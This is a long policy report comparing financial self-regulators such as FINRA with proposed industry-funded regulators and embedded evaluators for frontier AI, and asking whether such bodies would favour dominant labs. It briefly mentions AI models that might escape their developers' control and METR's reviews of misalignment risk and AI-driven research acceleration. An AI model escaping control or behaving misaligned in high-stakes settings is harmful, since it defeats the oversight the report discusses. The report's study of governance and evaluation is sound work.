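A written range of fines limits how lenient a regulator can be once it has decided what the violation was, and a narrower range limits it more. If fines for an offense can run from $50,000 to $300,000, a regulator can follow the rule and still fine one firm six times as much as another. A range of $80,000 to $120,000 would reduce that to at most 1.5 times as much, but it would also leave less room for real differences between cases.

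Ranges may also shift bargaining from the sanction to the charge. A firm facing a high minimum fine for fraud has a strong reason to negotiate for a charge of careless supervision instead, much as Gujarat's auditors, who knew the legal limit, reported numbers just below it. Every sanction would then fall within the published range, even if the regulator favoured large members when choosing charges.

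FINRA's yearly fine totals showed no obvious jump after the 2022 revision, but they are too crude to establish whether ranges work. A better test would check whether fines for similar violations became more consistent and whether large firms began settling for milder charges more often.

### A public majority on the board

A board does not decide most disciplinary cases, but it controls the budget and appoints the people who run enforcement. A public majority on the board should therefore have the most effect on what the regulator looks for. FINRA's public majority is so small that if two public governors missed a meeting, industry governors would outnumber the public ones there.

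The auditors' experience before 2002 suggests that independent overseers may have little power. Their peer review program had its own Public Oversight Board, which monitored how well self-regulation was working. In a passage that Hilary and Lennox quote, written shortly before the board dissolved, it complained that the profession had resisted or rejected attempts at reform. It also wrote that some people thought several of the five biggest audit firms saw the board as a "shield" for the profession.

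Public members may also know less about the business. The Cato Institute's *Reforming PCAOB* complains that only two of the PCAOB's five board members are certified public accountants with presumed experience of auditing public companies, and that the staff who write its standards largely lack recent experience of it. It blames this for the PCAOB's failure to keep its standards up to date with technology. The Cato Institute generally favors less regulation, and slow standards could have other causes, but there is a trade-off between independence and expertise, because people who understand an industry well have usually worked in it.

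If the SEC approves FINRA's November 2026 proposal to give industry governors a majority, researchers could run a much better test. They could compare matched cases against large and small firms before and after the change, using SEC cases as a benchmark. If large firms' fines fell from 90% of small firms' to 70%, while the ratio in SEC cases stayed the same, that would be good evidence that the public majority had limited favouritism. The test would take years, though, because many of the first cases under the new board would have begun under the old one.

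### A supervising agency that checks the work

Congress requires the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to review the SEC's supervision of FINRA every three years, so this supervision is unusually well documented.

GAO's *Securities Regulation* (2012) found large gaps in the SEC's oversight of FINRA. From 2005 to 2010, the SEC inspected FINRA's district offices 29 times and reviewed its examinations of brokerages every year. But it looked at FINRA's governance and funding only occasionally, and never at its executive pay or the transparency of its governance. SEC officials said they had limited resources and had focused on the programs they thought affected investors most. That focus was sensible for catching dishonest brokers but poorly suited to detecting undue influence by large members.

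The SEC later filled these gaps, and by 2018 its examinations had covered all ten areas that Congress had listed, including governance and funding, according to Mondaq's *GAO Reviews SEC Oversight of FINRA*. From fiscal 2018 to 2020 it completed 69 reviews of FINRA, according to GAO's *Securities Regulation* (2021). The SEC classed most of the problems it found as deficiencies, which are more serious than areas for improvement, and FINRA typically proposed a way to fix them.

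But FINRA generally didn't have to make those fixes. SEC officials explained that few specific rules govern how FINRA must oversee brokerages, so a poor examination program seldom breaks one. The SEC can take enforcement action if FINRA breaks a rule or fails in its legal duties, but as of 2021 its most recent action was in 2011. A decade without a case could mean FINRA had behaved well or the SEC was reluctant to act.

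It is also unclear what these reviews achieved. In 2015 GAO found that the SEC had not set specific performance goals for overseeing FINRA (ThinkAdvisor, *SEC urged to beef up FINRA oversight*, 2015). By 2021 the SEC's oversight office had ten performance measures, but they tracked whether staff had completed tasks such as meeting with FINRA. The office kept a spreadsheet of some deficiencies and proposed fixes, but had no written policy on which ones to follow up.

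SEC officials replied that counting problems would be misleading, because some are trivial and others serious. That is true, but GAO pointed out that the SEC could weight them by importance. Emily Gordy, a former senior vice president for enforcement at FINRA, called the oversight "a little loose" in InvestmentNews' *GAO recommends SEC tighten oversight of Finra*. She added that GAO had not found weaknesses in FINRA's examinations themselves. But GAO had not checked whether the SEC's findings were right, and the SEC kept their number and type confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether FINRA's deficiencies involved large members.

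Van Koten's laboratory experiments suggested that a government should check that a self-regulator does what it has announced. The SEC does check FINRA, and 45 of its 69 reviews closely resembled the repeat measurements in Gujarat, because SEC staff went back over FINRA's examination of a particular brokerage. Most of these reviews began with a referral from the SEC's own examiners, for instance after they found a problem that FINRA might have missed.

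The SEC did only about 15 of these reviews a year, when the industry had more than 3,400 firms. If FINRA examined even a quarter of those firms each year, the SEC was rechecking fewer than 2% of the examinations, compared with 20% of readings in Gujarat. The SEC also didn't choose most of these cases at random. A review that starts with a referral can catch a mistake someone has already noticed, but it can't show how often FINRA makes mistakes or whether it makes more at large firms.

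The SEC could test for favouritism by checking a random sample of the matters that FINRA closed without a charge. Suppose it drew 100 matters involving large firms and 100 involving small ones, and decided that FINRA should have brought charges in 30 of the large-firm matters and 15 of the small-firm ones. If FINRA were equally likely to make this mistake for both groups, a difference that big would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. The SEC could publish the totals without naming any firm.

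The SEC might also favour large firms. Gadinis found that the SEC was less likely to ban people from big firms, so its staff might agree too readily when FINRA treated a big firm leniently. Removing the firm's name and size from the file would help in simple cases, but in complicated ones the reviewers would probably guess which bank was involved.

### The safeguards ranked

The table runs from the strongest evidence to the weakest.

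| Safeguard | Stage it protects | Evidence | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned auditors, pay from a central fund, random re-checks and accuracy pay | Detection | Randomized experiment with 80% fewer false reports | Parts tested only together, and only on small and medium factories |
| Inspectors whom the firm does not choose | Detection | Same audit firms compared under peer review and PCAOB inspection | Inspectors' powers changed at the same time |
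| Published verdicts | Sanctions, by adding a loss of clients | Audit firms lost 6.8% of clients after bad opinions | Mostly small firms |
| Post-employment restrictions | Charging and sanctions | Small benefits estimated from a model | Measured the burden of regulations instead of fines |
| Review by a supervising agency | All stages | Laboratory games and GAO's accounts of SEC reviews | No measure of the effect on FINRA's decisions |
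| Written sanction ranges | Sanctions | No obvious jump in FINRA's fines after 2022 | Mix of cases changes from year to year |
| All-public arbitration panels | Arbitration awards | Awards from all-public and mixed panels | Customers choose the type of panel |
| Public-majority board | Priorities and budget, before any case | History of the NASD and the auditors' oversight board | Other reforms happened at the same time |
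| Published reasons for decisions | Charging and sanctions | Mainly reasoning | No measured effect |

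## What industry-funded AI bodies have been proposed, and who would control them?

In 2026, several people proposed an industry-funded regulator for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. Most said little about who would choose its board or what it could do to a company that broke its rules. FINRA got a public majority on its board only after the SEC found serious failings at its predecessor, but the founders of a new AI regulator could include one from the start, along with most of the other safeguards.

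### From April to July

*AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, April 2026) argued that competition keeps labs from being careful. A lab that spends longer on safety releases its models later, loses customers and may lose the investors who fund its next model. If the same rules bound every lab, none would lose business by following them. Thomas wanted Congress to create a supervising agency and require labs to join a self-regulatory organization (SRO). The SRO would grow out of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that every major lab except xAI had already joined, and would have perhaps a dozen members.

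In June, the government gave the labs a reason to want a more predictable regulator. It imposed export controls that led Anthropic to temporarily disable two of its models, and OpenAI made significant changes to a model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called these demands excessive, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), which reprints Bloomberg's report. Newsday reported that President Trump also signed an order that month letting developers volunteer their models for up to a month of federal vetting before release.

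The labs then published their own plans. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) would make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) the main federal institution for frontier AI safety. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) instead proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization" (FARO), which the industry would fund and a federal agency would oversee.

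Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, made a similar proposal under his own name on July 14. His essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, called for a standards body modeled on FINRA that would test AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Microsoft's chief executive endorsed the idea, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, rivals of Hassabis and of each other, both called it thoughtful, according to Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?* Three days after the essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC, and that the White House chief of staff was reviewing it.

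### What the proposals say and leave out

The table uses the more detailed design that Thomas published on July 30.

| | Thomas, July | Google | Hassabis | Bessent plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Computing providers, through a levy | Industry; shares not stated | Mostly industry; shares not stated | Not known |
| Who sits on the board | Elected industry governors and a majority of independents | Independent directors and industry representatives; proportions not stated | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives; proportions not stated | Not known |
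| Which models | Those of developers above a training threshold, including models for internal use | Above the same threshold at first, later by capability | Those above benchmark thresholds, whether open or closed, from any country | Top models; threshold not known |
| Is testing voluntary? | No, once Congress passes a law | Audits voluntary at first; labs could later have to take them | Voluntary at first, later required for release in the US | Not known |
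| Who supervises | A new agency built from CAISI | Commerce, Treasury, Energy or another agency | Federal government; agency not named | SEC |
| After a failed test | Fixes, extra tests or monitoring; suspension or large fines for major violations | A chance to correct problems; no penalties stated | No US release once testing is compulsory; no fines or appeals stated | Not known |

The training threshold is 10<sup>26</sup> floating point operations, a measure of the computation used to train a model. Google and Thomas both regard it as a placeholder because the amount of computation is a poor guide to what a model can do.

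The first stage of Google's plan has an important weakness. Until common standards exist, auditors would check only whether a lab had followed its own published safety framework. The lab could hire the auditor itself, then respond to the findings and plan corrections before the auditor finalized the report, which would go to the FARO in confidence. Gujarat's factories also hired their own auditors, with poor results. Google suggests using well-established audit firms, which have more of a reputation to protect, but it doesn't suggest that the FARO choose or pay them. Google's announcement of the plan, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026), describes the audits as voluntary.

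In Hassabis's plan, labs would initially share models "up to 30 days before release". That is a maximum, so a lab that shared a model two days before release would still comply. Kahn reported the period as at least 30 days, a much stricter rule. Once testing became compulsory, a model that failed could not be sold in the United States, but Hassabis doesn't say in his essay whether the lab could keep using it internally. He would also let the body coordinate a slowdown in development among the labs if the danger were serious enough, which goes further than anything in Google's paper.

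It's too early to judge the Bessent plan. Bloomberg's sources said it would give Wall Street and Silicon Valley a larger role in setting safety standards, but it was unclear which tests the regulator would use, who would fund it and what the SEC would do.

### How Thomas's design would work

In April, Thomas proposed a body in which the labs paid the fees and every member firm had a seat on the board. In July, he revised his plan so that the labs would elect a smaller number of industry governors and no single firm could easily push through rules that favored it. Independent governors would outnumber the industry governors by two or three. He cites FINRA's public majority as a precedent, although FINRA has since asked the SEC to let it switch to an industry majority.

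A candidate for an independent seat would need the support of most industry governors and most sitting independents. The supervising agency could veto the candidate but not appoint its own. Thomas wants independent governors whom the labs respect, and this rule would probably produce them, but it would also give the labs a say in who oversees them. On a board of seven independents and five industry governors, any three industry governors could block every new independent. If they did this until two independent seats were vacant, the board would be split five to five. Thomas doesn't say what would happen in a deadlock, or whether each lab would have one vote in elections for the industry seats.

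The levy on computing providers is meant to reduce the labs' leverage. Suppose customers spend $200 billion a year on computing and the levy is 0.1%. The SRO would receive $200 million, and if providers passed on the whole cost, a lab that bought $20 billion of computing would bear $20 million, or 10% of the budget. Under the April version, each of five equal members would have paid 20% directly. The lab also couldn't withhold the money, because its provider would pay the levy. But some labs, including Google, run their own data centers, and Thomas doesn't explain how the levy would treat computing that a company supplies itself. The law would set upper and lower limits on the levy, so the labs couldn't underfund the SRO and it couldn't grow without limit.

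The supervising agency would have several ways to act if the SRO did not:

- It could ask for a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write the rule itself if the SRO's response was inadequate.
- It could bring its own cases against labs.
- It could examine the SRO and punish it for neglecting its duties.

It would also approve the SRO's rules and budget, hear appeals, and decide which companies must join. Thomas gives it this last power because labs already in the SRO would be tempted to choose membership criteria that suit themselves. DeMarzo and colleagues' model gives some support to this design. Van Koten's experiments suggest that the power to examine the SRO may matter most, because the threat of government action works only if the government can see what the SRO does.

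The SRO's enforcement staff would audit a lab's work from its choice of training data to its monitoring after release. Models would have to pass safety tests before deployment, even if only the lab's own employees would use them. If a lab disputed a finding, the two sides would first try to reach a settlement focused on fixing the problem. A few cases would go to formal adjudication, with appeals to the board, the agency and then a federal court. Thomas expects the SRO to impose the lighter sanctions, such as extra testing, and the agency to handle suspensions and large fines. This is more detail than any of the other plans offers, but he gives no figures for the fines and doesn't say whether the SRO would publish its findings.

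The supervising agency might be unstable. Thomas would build it from the parts of CAISI that test models and coordinate with other agencies. But CAISI's director resigned in July after about three months, and the administration had already replaced its first choice for the job because he once worked for Anthropic, according to Kahn. Thomas accepts that the president would control any supervising agency, because presidents can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. In his design, independence comes from the SRO's board, which alone could remove its members.

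### Who should write the rules?

Many critics object to AI companies having any part in writing their own rules. Twenty organizations, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, and five individuals wrote to the Senate on September 16. They asked that "the government, not AI companies" set binding safety standards, that independent audits be compulsory, and that states keep the right to pass stricter laws. ARI (2026), an advocacy group that also signed the letter, published it.

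The letter doesn't mention SROs, and Thomas could reply that his supervising agency would approve every rule and could write its own. That probably wouldn't satisfy the signatories, because the labs would still help draft most of the rules, and an agency with fewer experts would find it hard to notice what a draft had left out. Thomas acknowledges that the SEC rarely uses its power to rewrite FINRA's rules.

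Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us*, written for the Roosevelt Institute, takes a milder position. Steele thinks financial history leaves room for SROs as part of AI regulation but never all of it, and worries about locking in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors. This position is compatible with an SRO under a strong agency, but it counts against a plan in which the private body comes first and the government's powers remain vague, as they do in Hassabis's essay.

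*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that only neutral money from outside the industry should fund the work of defining what "safe" means, though industry money could pay for shared testing equipment. It compares companies that fund their own evaluators to the bond issuers that paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 crisis. Thomas's levy would weaken the link between payer and regulator, but it would not meet the article's standard for neutral funding, because the labs would still bear much of the cost.

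Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, objected mainly to the voluntary start in Hassabis's plan. According to Kahn, Bengio said he understood the pragmatic case for it but wanted independent audits and a precise roadmap to compulsory rules. Hassabis says formal requirements "could quickly follow" once the tests prove effective, but he doesn't say who would decide whether they are effective. If the labs had a say, they could keep testing voluntary by never agreeing that the tests were good enough.

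Securities regulation offers a precedent for starting with voluntary membership. Joseph Hoefer of the firm Monument Advocacy notes in the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) that Congress did not generally require brokers to join an SRO until 1983. But the first federal law on securities SROs dates from 1934, so a voluntary stage can last for decades. Hoefer would have any compulsory AI regulator expire after five years unless Congress voted to renew it. Lawmakers could then close a regulator that had become a cartel for the largest labs, though the labs could also lobby them to let a strict one expire.

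### Speed, pay and the Constitution

Supporters of an SRO argue that a government agency could not hire the right people or keep up with the technology. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, so 100 of them would cost $100 million. Congress could in theory let an agency pay such salaries, collect fees from the industry and skip the usual rulemaking procedures, but Thomas says Congress has never given a direct regulator all of these advantages and has repeatedly given them to SROs. This is a fair point about how Congress tends to act, but it doesn't show that a private body has to handle enforcement as well as testing. A government agency could punish labs based on tests run by better-paid private experts.

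The Cato Institute doubts that a private regulator would stay fast. Stock exchanges largely governed themselves after 1934, but failures led Congress to give the SEC much more power over them in 1975, and self-regulation gradually came to resemble federal administration. An AI regulator that could keep a product worth billions off the market would face the same pressure. It would have too much unaccountable power if the government supervised it loosely, but close supervision would bring the approvals, appeals and delays that it was supposed to avoid.

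Cato would therefore divide the work among several private bodies, each under an agency that already knows the subject. A cybersecurity body might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and a biological risk body to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would set minimum standards for all of them. The private bodies would test and recommend, but only the government could impose fines or block a release, or it would at least have to review those decisions before they took effect.

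Separating testing from punishment would leave the labs with fewer decisions to influence. But Cato also wants the evaluators to compete, and if labs could choose among them, an evaluator might attract business by being lenient. Cato recognizes this danger and relies on the common minimum to limit it. It's also unclear which existing agency would supervise tests for a model that might escape its developer's control, since that risk doesn't belong to any one sector.

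The Washington Legal Foundation argues that Congress can't create an AI version of FINRA because FINRA itself is unconstitutional. *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (Morgan, 2026) bases this argument on the Appointments Clause, which sets out how the president and Congress appoint federal officers. FINRA's staff enforce federal law without being appointed this way. If courts accepted this argument, they would probably reject Thomas's design too, since its main protection against political interference is a private board that the president can't dismiss.

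Courts have so far focused more on whether the government reviews FINRA's decisions in time. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel the brokerage Alpine Securities through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the case. FINRA changed its rules, and in April 2026 a district court rejected Alpine's broader challenge, according to Hoefer. An AI body that left severe penalties to a government agency would therefore be easier to defend in court, but the Washington Legal Foundation's objection would remain until higher courts rejected it.

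### Where matters stood in early December

By early December 2026, none of these bodies existed. The administration had circulated a draft executive order calling for a self-regulatory organization for the leading labs, but the order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

Instead, on September 29, Trump and senior executives of six companies signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control:

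1. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees all of this and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

The accord creates no new legal requirements and no regulator. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, so it is closer to the chemical industry's voluntary codes than to FINRA. Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

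The main proposals in Congress would give more power to the government than to an industry body. Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight in a civilian-led federal framework, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). Nolan also reports that smaller labs were unhappy that the administration had not published its own rulebook for testing models. If only the largest labs know what the tests involve, they can prepare sooner than smaller ones.

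Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released a framework for a government-run alternative in October. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would write the standards, government and outside experts would test models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm that labs were complying. This plan was also vague about what would happen to a lab that failed. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that it had no legislative text and left enforcement for later, though an aide said it could include civil or criminal penalties.

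The November midterm elections made these plans somewhat more likely to advance, because Democrats take the majority in January. The technology industry group Chamber of Progress has asked the new Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille (2026), in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). But Trump still opposed regulation in September and could veto a bill. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the election but thinks a federal standard is possible.

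A private self-regulatory organization may set AI rules before Congress does. On December 1 the Long-Term Stock Exchange announced that it had filed proposed AI safety standards with the SEC. The standards would require annual independent examinations of companies' AI risk policies and safeguards, along with public reports, according to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026). But a lab that disliked the standards could list its shares on another exchange.

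### The evaluators already inside the labs

Meanwhile, some labs have let outsiders examine their work under private contracts. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, nearly the same access as Anthropic's own staff. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

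OpenAI followed in November with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within an agreed scope |
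| Can the lab veto a report? | No | Assessors publish independently |
| Can the lab redact? | Yes, narrowly | Yes, confidential information |
| Can the lab delay publication? | No such power announced | It can request a delay |

Even a narrow power to redact can remove a lot of important evidence. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, and METR could still publish its conclusions, but readers couldn't check them against the redacted evidence.

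Unlike the proposed regulators, these agreements already exist, and they give evaluators a closer look at the labs than most outsiders have had. But the labs chose the evaluators and agreed the terms with them. A lab that ended its agreement would face bad publicity but could keep releasing models, whereas a brokerage that refuses to give FINRA documents can lose its right to do business.

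## Would an AI body go easier on the dominant labs, and what would prevent it?

No AI body exists yet, so any answer is a forecast based on other industries. An industry-funded body would probably go easier on the dominant labs, the few companies that develop the most capable models, when it judged borderline test results, granted extra time or agreed on what to publish. It could more easily be strict about delaying a release.

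FINRA is only partly comparable to an AI body because it mostly punishes past conduct, while an AI body would mostly decide whether a model was safe enough to use. That is closer to grading a nuclear plant or rating a bond than to fining a broker, so evidence about ratings and inspections is a better guide than evidence about fines. It is also unproven that fees make FINRA lenient. The SEC banned fewer people from big firms even though it collected no fees from them, so changing who pays for an AI body probably wouldn't be enough to prevent leniency toward the dominant labs.

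### Where labs differ from brokerages

An AI body would have only about five large members, so it could hardly threaten to expel one. But it could examine all of them year-round, and its staff would have few small members to bring quick, easy cases against.

Access is a bigger problem. The Council on Foreign Relations article explains that AI evaluators get it at a company's discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and one release at a time. Even an evaluator that doesn't depend on labs for money can depend on them for access. METR, for example, takes no funding from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of frontier labs, but it uses a significant amount of free model time from the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists financial and operational independence among the things an evaluator needs. That standard is sensible, but an evaluator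 that needs the lab's permission to do its job doesn't fully meet it. A law could guarantee access, though the labs would still understand their own models best.

Evaluators' careers also give some reason for concern, because their next employer may well be a lab. That makes them more like the credit analysts who inflated ratings for their future employers than the SEC lawyers who joined defense firms. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees and that it shares a research center with some lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. These ties make favoritism easier, but they aren't evidence that it has happened.

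Rivalry between labs should make an AI body stricter, but labs may not report each other often. Thomas argues that labs will want their rivals scrutinized because each rule burdens some labs more than others, so some lab always gains from enforcing it. Drug companies had a similar motive and could read each other's advertisements, yet they made only about a quarter of the complaints in Britain and Sweden. Labs can't watch each other's training runs, and they have little reason to complain about something they all do, such as using new models internally before outsiders have tested them.

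An accident at one lab could bring harsher laws for all of them, which gives them a reason to police one another, as nuclear utilities do. But most utilities didn't compete for customers. If one lab lost the public's trust, the others might gain its customers, as Arthur Andersen's rivals did.

### Six decisions, from coverage to publication

A dominant lab could gain from the coverage threshold by influencing who else is covered. It can't gain much by exempting itself, because it would be above any plausible threshold. If compliance cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.1% of spending for a lab that spends $20 billion and 10% for a start-up that spends $200 million. A higher threshold would spare the start-up the cost but also leave it without a vote. Thomas would rather include start-ups that develop new models, since taking part costs little compared with computing at that scale.

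Labs could also benefit from influencing the thresholds that define danger. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for the automation of AI research among the changes since its previous report. There can be good reasons for such a change, but a company could also change a threshold to avoid crossing it. The closest precedent is the influence of market makers at the NASD, which is one historical case and not a measured effect.

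The labs would have more influence over the design of tests. Thomas proposes that they lend staff to the committees that draft technical rules, which would bring in badly needed expertise. Those employees might also steer the tests toward risks their employer had already dealt with, and their employer would know about upcoming rules before smaller developers did. Again, the main evidence is the NASD's history.

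Borderline results leave the most room for favoritism. Suppose a test scores a model's ability to help make a biological weapon, with a limit of 50. The model scores 44, with a standard error of 5. One evaluator passes it because 44 is below 50. Another wants to be 95% sure that the true score is below 50, and fails it because the upper confidence bound is about 52. Both rules are defensible, so a body could apply the first to a dominant lab and the second to a start-up, and each decision would look reasonable on its own.

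A rich lab could also pass the stricter test honestly by paying for four times as many test runs. That would halve the standard error, and if the score stayed at 44, the upper bound would fall to about 48. A start-up with an equally safe model might not be able to afford the extra runs. The evidence for leniency in such judgments is fairly good. It includes the case of the credit analysts and the SEC's record of charging large audit firms much less often than small ones after similar misreporting by their clients.

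Labs would ask for extra time when a model already on sale failed a test. If a dominant lab's model earned $500 million a month and a start-up's earned $5 million, an extra month would be worth 100 times as much to the dominant lab, which could afford to argue for it at length. Withdrawing the dominant lab's model would also disrupt far more customers, but leaving it on sale would expose far more people to the flaw, so size is a reason both to grant extra time and to refuse it. The nearest evidence is the SEC's waivers, most of which went to large financial firms, although nobody has fully controlled for the seriousness of their violations.

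An AI body could be stricter about delaying a new release, because customers would still have the old model. The AI Now Institute argues that penalties for the biggest technology firms often amount to "little more than a budget line", while the Food and Drug Administration is powerful because drug companies can't sell a drug without its approval. The closing of the Peach Bottom nuclear plant also suggests that stopping an operation can work where warnings have failed.

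The same delay would hurt some developers more than others, though. A start-up with $60 million in the bank that spends $10 million a month would use up half its money in a three-month delay. A dominant lab might lose less than it seemed to, because it could use the delayed model to help build the next one. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that a model can already be at work inside a lab while the public knows only the previous generation. A delay that covered only public release would therefore be easiest on the labs with the most to gain from internal use.

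The last decision is whether to publish, and the dominant labs would have the best arguments for secrecy because they have the most information that competitors want to see.

### How METR has treated Anthropic

METR's recent work on Anthropic includes a borderline result. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's public August report said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. The private version gave a central estimate for the speedup factor of just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR saw the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

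The factor of 2 mattered because it is a threshold in Anthropic's own safety policy. The company counts progress as dramatically accelerated if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is a plausible cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). An estimate of 1.97 is below 2, but nobody can measure research speed that precisely. METR's main estimate from benchmark scores was 1.9, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

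According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. That same week in November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks the company had already crossed it. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's previous report on the same risk did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise it.

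So METR has been willing to criticize a company whose cooperation it needs. That counts against the simplest fear about evaluators, that they will approve whatever a lab writes. However, readers can't fully check METR's judgment because of Anthropic's redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. According to Brinsa, METR said that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal", and Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged the problem.

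In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them if the alternative was no report, and wants Congress to subpoena the full version. A subpoena would be unnecessary if a supervising agency had the right to read unredacted reports.

A lab's formal rights over a review are a poor guide to how much of it readers see. Anthropic could veto publication of an October review of another part of the August report, or redact anything in it, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. In November, Anthropic could redact only non-public information, yet it removed most of the key evidence, probably because the November assessment used a lot of internal data, while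 the October review relied only on Anthropic's own report.

METR has acknowledged that its need for good relations with labs affects its work. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and any of them could have withdrawn partway through without the public finding out. METR set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and these compromises may have been necessary to get four competitors to take part. But a regulator that avoided comparisons couldn't show that it treated its members equally.

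All this is limited evidence on whether large and small developers are treated differently. METR can't penalize anyone, and it has published no comparable reviews of small developers. The reviews it does publish depend on which labs give it access. METR's *Updates* lists six reviews or tests of Anthropic's models and systems in 2026, up to early November, and two of OpenAI's. Counting critical findings would therefore make the lab that gives the most access look the worst.

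### Who would stand where small brokerages stand?

In AI, some of the firms with the least influence could be large. Under Thomas's design, even huge foreign companies would have to comply with the rules without voting or holding board seats. He thinks any other arrangement would be untenable, because foreign nationals couldn't get the security clearances needed for some tests and Congress would never let a Chinese company vote on American rules. He is probably right, but the members could then write rules that mainly burdened competitors with no vote.

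Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would be in a similar position. American companies that deployed these models would have to pay for safety testing and compliance and answer to the supervising agency without taking part in the SRO. Thomas would reduce the burden with a public registry of approved models, tested at public expense. If a model failed, whoever submitted it would pay for retesting.

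An AI body would have good reason to be stricter with open-weight models, because a developer can't recall one after people have downloaded it. The body might reasonably give the developer of a closed model 30 days to fix a flaw but refuse to approve an open model with the same flaw. A fair comparison would therefore match models by how dangerous they were and how easily the developer could correct them. If the body was still stricter with open models in that comparison, it might be protecting its members.

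Start-ups above the threshold would at least get a vote, but they could easily lose to the bigger labs in elections for a limited number of industry seats. They could also face stricter tests because they arrived later. Suppose a dominant lab's model passes in March, and the body tightens its test in May. A start-up that reaches the same level of ability in June then faces a harder test for an equally dangerous model. The new test may be better, but it would give the earlier lab an advantage, even if nobody intended that. The body could avoid this by retesting models already on the market whenever it changed a test.

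### What the body loses when its largest payer objects

A hypothetical AI body has a budget of $150 million. It spends $60 million on computing, security and offices, and $90 million on 90 engineers at $1 million each, which is Thomas's estimate of what a good engineer costs. Five labs pay voluntary dues of $60 million, $37.5 million, $30 million, $15 million and $7.5 million.

If the largest lab objects to a finding and leaves, the body loses 40% of its income. It still has to pay its fixed costs, so it can keep only 30 of its 90 engineers. To make up the difference, the other four labs would have to pay two thirds more in dues, while their biggest competitor was no longer bound by the rules.

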